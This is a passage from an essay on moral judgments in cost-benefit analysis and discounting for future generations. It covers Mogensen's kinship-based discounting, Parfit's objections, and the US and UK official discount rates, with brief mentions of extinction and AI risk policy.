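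Most people consider it proper for a mother to leave her whole estate to her son. When she votes, the same mother may think that the government should treat every child equally, including children who haven't been born. Her will is then a poor guide to the policy she would support, even if economists have measured her concern for her son without error.

Shulman and Thornley try to bring such judgments into cost-benefit analysis. They follow Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people lose something when a policy violates their moral commitments, and that agencies should measure the loss by what people would pay to prevent it. American agencies have sometimes done this. When the Department of Justice drafted rules on access for disabled people, it noted that the benefits would exceed the costs if people who don't use wheelchairs were willing to pay pennies each on average. In 1989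 an appeals court struck down the Interior Department's method of valuing environmental damage because it left out the value of knowing that a pristine wilderness exists.

Sagoff would object that a moral judgment is a claim about what is right, so we should assess the reasons for it rather than how much people would pay to see it followed. Relying on willingness to pay also gives rich people more influence. Suppose one citizen would pay $1,000 to let a risky AI project continue, and nine others would pay $50 each to stop it. The project would pass a cost-benefit analysis by $550 but lose a vote nine to one.

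People can endorse many expensive goals at once, so their judgments alone are not enough to guide policy. In Coleman and colleagues' surveys, preventing extinction was no longer the top priority once people had to rank it against other issues. A government has to know how much health care or education people would give up to prevent extinction. Voting on a tax that everyone pays would force citizens to consider the cost without giving the rich more votes.

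### Favouring nearer generations

Most people think parents may put their own children ahead of strangers. Mogensen argues that this could justify some pure time preference. A man can care more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking she has a higher moral status. Similarly, people today might give more weight to their children than to their grandchildren, and less to each later generation, without thinking that later lives matter less in themselves. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship.

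Parfit accepted part of this idea. He allowed that perhaps we should care more about our children than our grandchildren, but he saw no reason to care more about the fifteenth generation than the sixteenth. He also denied that kinship matters when a government inflicts grave harms. For example, he argued that if nuclear tests would kill several people, the American government shouldn't move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the victims would be foreigners.

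Mogensen replies that kinship does affect the ethics of harm. It may be permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, but doing so seems much worse if the one is your own child. This is a convincing case for an extra duty to our own children, but it doesn't show that killing strangers needs less justification than usual, which was Parfit's worry about the tests.

The two largely agree that the discount should level off, which matters a great deal for extinction. Mogensen suggests that we should never value a distant descendant less than we value a stranger alive today. Pure time preference of 1.5% a year would give someone living 500 years from now a weight of 1/1,710. Only someone who valued one member of their own group more than 1,710 living strangers could accept that weight. Mogensen considers such a preference excessive and proposes that the weight should never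 fall below about 1/500.

The weights implied by measured altruism parameters soon fall below this floor. With a generational weight of 0.067, the lowest in the calibrated models, great-grandchildren count for less than 1/500. With a weight of 0.31, near the top of the range, weights drop below 1/500 at the sixth generation after the present one. The table shows the combined weight on all later generations, relative to the present one, with and without the floor. It assumes 25-year generations, constant population and wellbeing, and full credit for future people's existence.

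| How much longer humanity lasts | β = 0.067 | β = 0.067 with floor | β = 0.31 | β = 0.31 with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 years | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| 1 million years | 0.07 | 80 | 0.45 | 80 |

If humanity could last a million years, the measured parameter would hardly matter, because almost all of the total would come from generations at the floor. The floor of 1/500 is only Mogensen's judgment about how far partiality can reasonably go. But even a floor of 1/50,000 would add 0.8 to the total over a million years, more than either measured weight gives on its own.

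Mogensen accepts that discounting for kinship might require very great sacrifices. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that without pure time preference a society might have to save at least two thirds of its income, which he found unacceptable. Discounting for kinship wouldn't rule out a savings rate that high.

Kinship also gives a government no single discount rate to use for everyone, because each person has different descendants. Nor does it give a person a reason to value a future stranger less than a present one. For example, an American deciding whether to help poor people abroad now or a century from now is usually unrelated to both groups.

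Mogensen answers by considering what humanity as a whole has reason to do. In one example, two mothers who don't know each other can together save two of three drowning people. Each mother has one child among the three, and the third person is a stranger to both. Neither mother has a personal reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save both children. Similarly, everyone in the next generation is the child of someone alive today, and all later people descend from the present generation as a whole. Mogensen thinks this perspective suits problems that need international coordination, including risks from AI.

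The perspective would help justify a refuge that saved very few family lines, because the survivors' descendants would still be humanity's descendants. But humanity isn't anyone's parent, and Mogensen leaves open how parents' reasons could become reasons for a group. It is also unclear whether the group consists of individual people or states. A national government acting alone, or a company racing its competitors, can't simply claim to be acting for everyone alive.

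Even if partiality is permissible, a government doesn't have to show as much of it as is allowed. Most people think a parent may buy their child an expensive present, but may also buy a cheaper one and give the difference to charity. Mogensen suggests that the partiality we are required to show is much weaker than the partiality we are allowed. Citizens could therefore reasonably choose a policy that gives later generations more weight than β implies, even if β is measured perfectly and the level of concern it describes is permissible.

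Partiality also doesn't settle whether it is bad if later generations never exist. A couple who decide not to have a child are not neglecting a family member. Applying kinship to extinction, as in the table, assumes that possible descendants already count.

### What official rules use

American regulators follow Circular A-4. The Biden administration lowered the circular's main discount rate to 2% in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the White House budget office to restore the 2003 version. That version uses 3% and 7%, the two rates that Shulman and Thornley cite. The 3% rate is based on the return on long-term government bonds, and the 7% rate represents the return on private capital. A benefit of $100 a century from now counts for about $5.20 today at 3% and 12 cents at 7%.

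These rates come from markets, which is close to Nordhaus's approach. But the 2003 circular also says that people's impatience about their own consumption may not justify favouring the present generation over later ones. When a rule has important effects on later generations, agencies may add a calculation with a lower but positive rate.

Britain starts from welfare. Until 2003 its government based the rate on what money would have earned in the private sector, and since then HM Treasury has used the Ramsey formula. In 2026 the government cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, as the University of York (2026) reported, following the review by Freeman and Groom. The review reached the same headline figure by changing several components:

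| Component | Earlier guidance | Freeman and Groom's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wealth effect | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Allowance for rare economic disasters | None | −0.5% |
| Allowance for risk | 1% | 1% |
| Headline rate | 3.5% | 3%, after rounding |

Neither country's rate is based on a measured altruism parameter. American market rates partly reflect what people save for their heirs, but they also reflect impatience, risk and expected growth. Freeman and Groom kept pure time preference at 0.5% based on expert opinion and the best available evidence, while noting that good estimates of social preferences are scarce. They then compared the risk-free part of the rate with government bond yields, a survey of interested groups and other countries' rules. Their method therefore starts from an ethical framework and uses market evidence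 as a check.

Freeman and Groom keep the allowance for risk at 1% but change what it covers. In the earlier guidance, it included an unspecified amount of extinction risk. They use it for the risk that a project's benefits rise and fall with the economy, which would make it easier to avoid counting extinction risk twice.

One recommendation is a discount rate of only 1.5% for projects that help most when society is doing badly, such as pandemic preparation. Some AI safety spending might qualify, because money is worth more to people made poor by a disaster. That reasoning doesn't cover extinction, which would leave nobody to benefit.

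Freeman and Groom also recommend dropping the extra calculation that leaves out pure time preference. For projects that affect several generations, officials would instead show the undiscounted benefits over time, so that ministers could discuss fairness separately. This is close to Parfit's advice to judge each reason on its own. Eden found that parents' altruism would hardly affect how officials who also count future people should divide consumption between generations. But an official assessing extinction would still have to decide whether preventing future people from existing is a loss, which no discount rate can settle.
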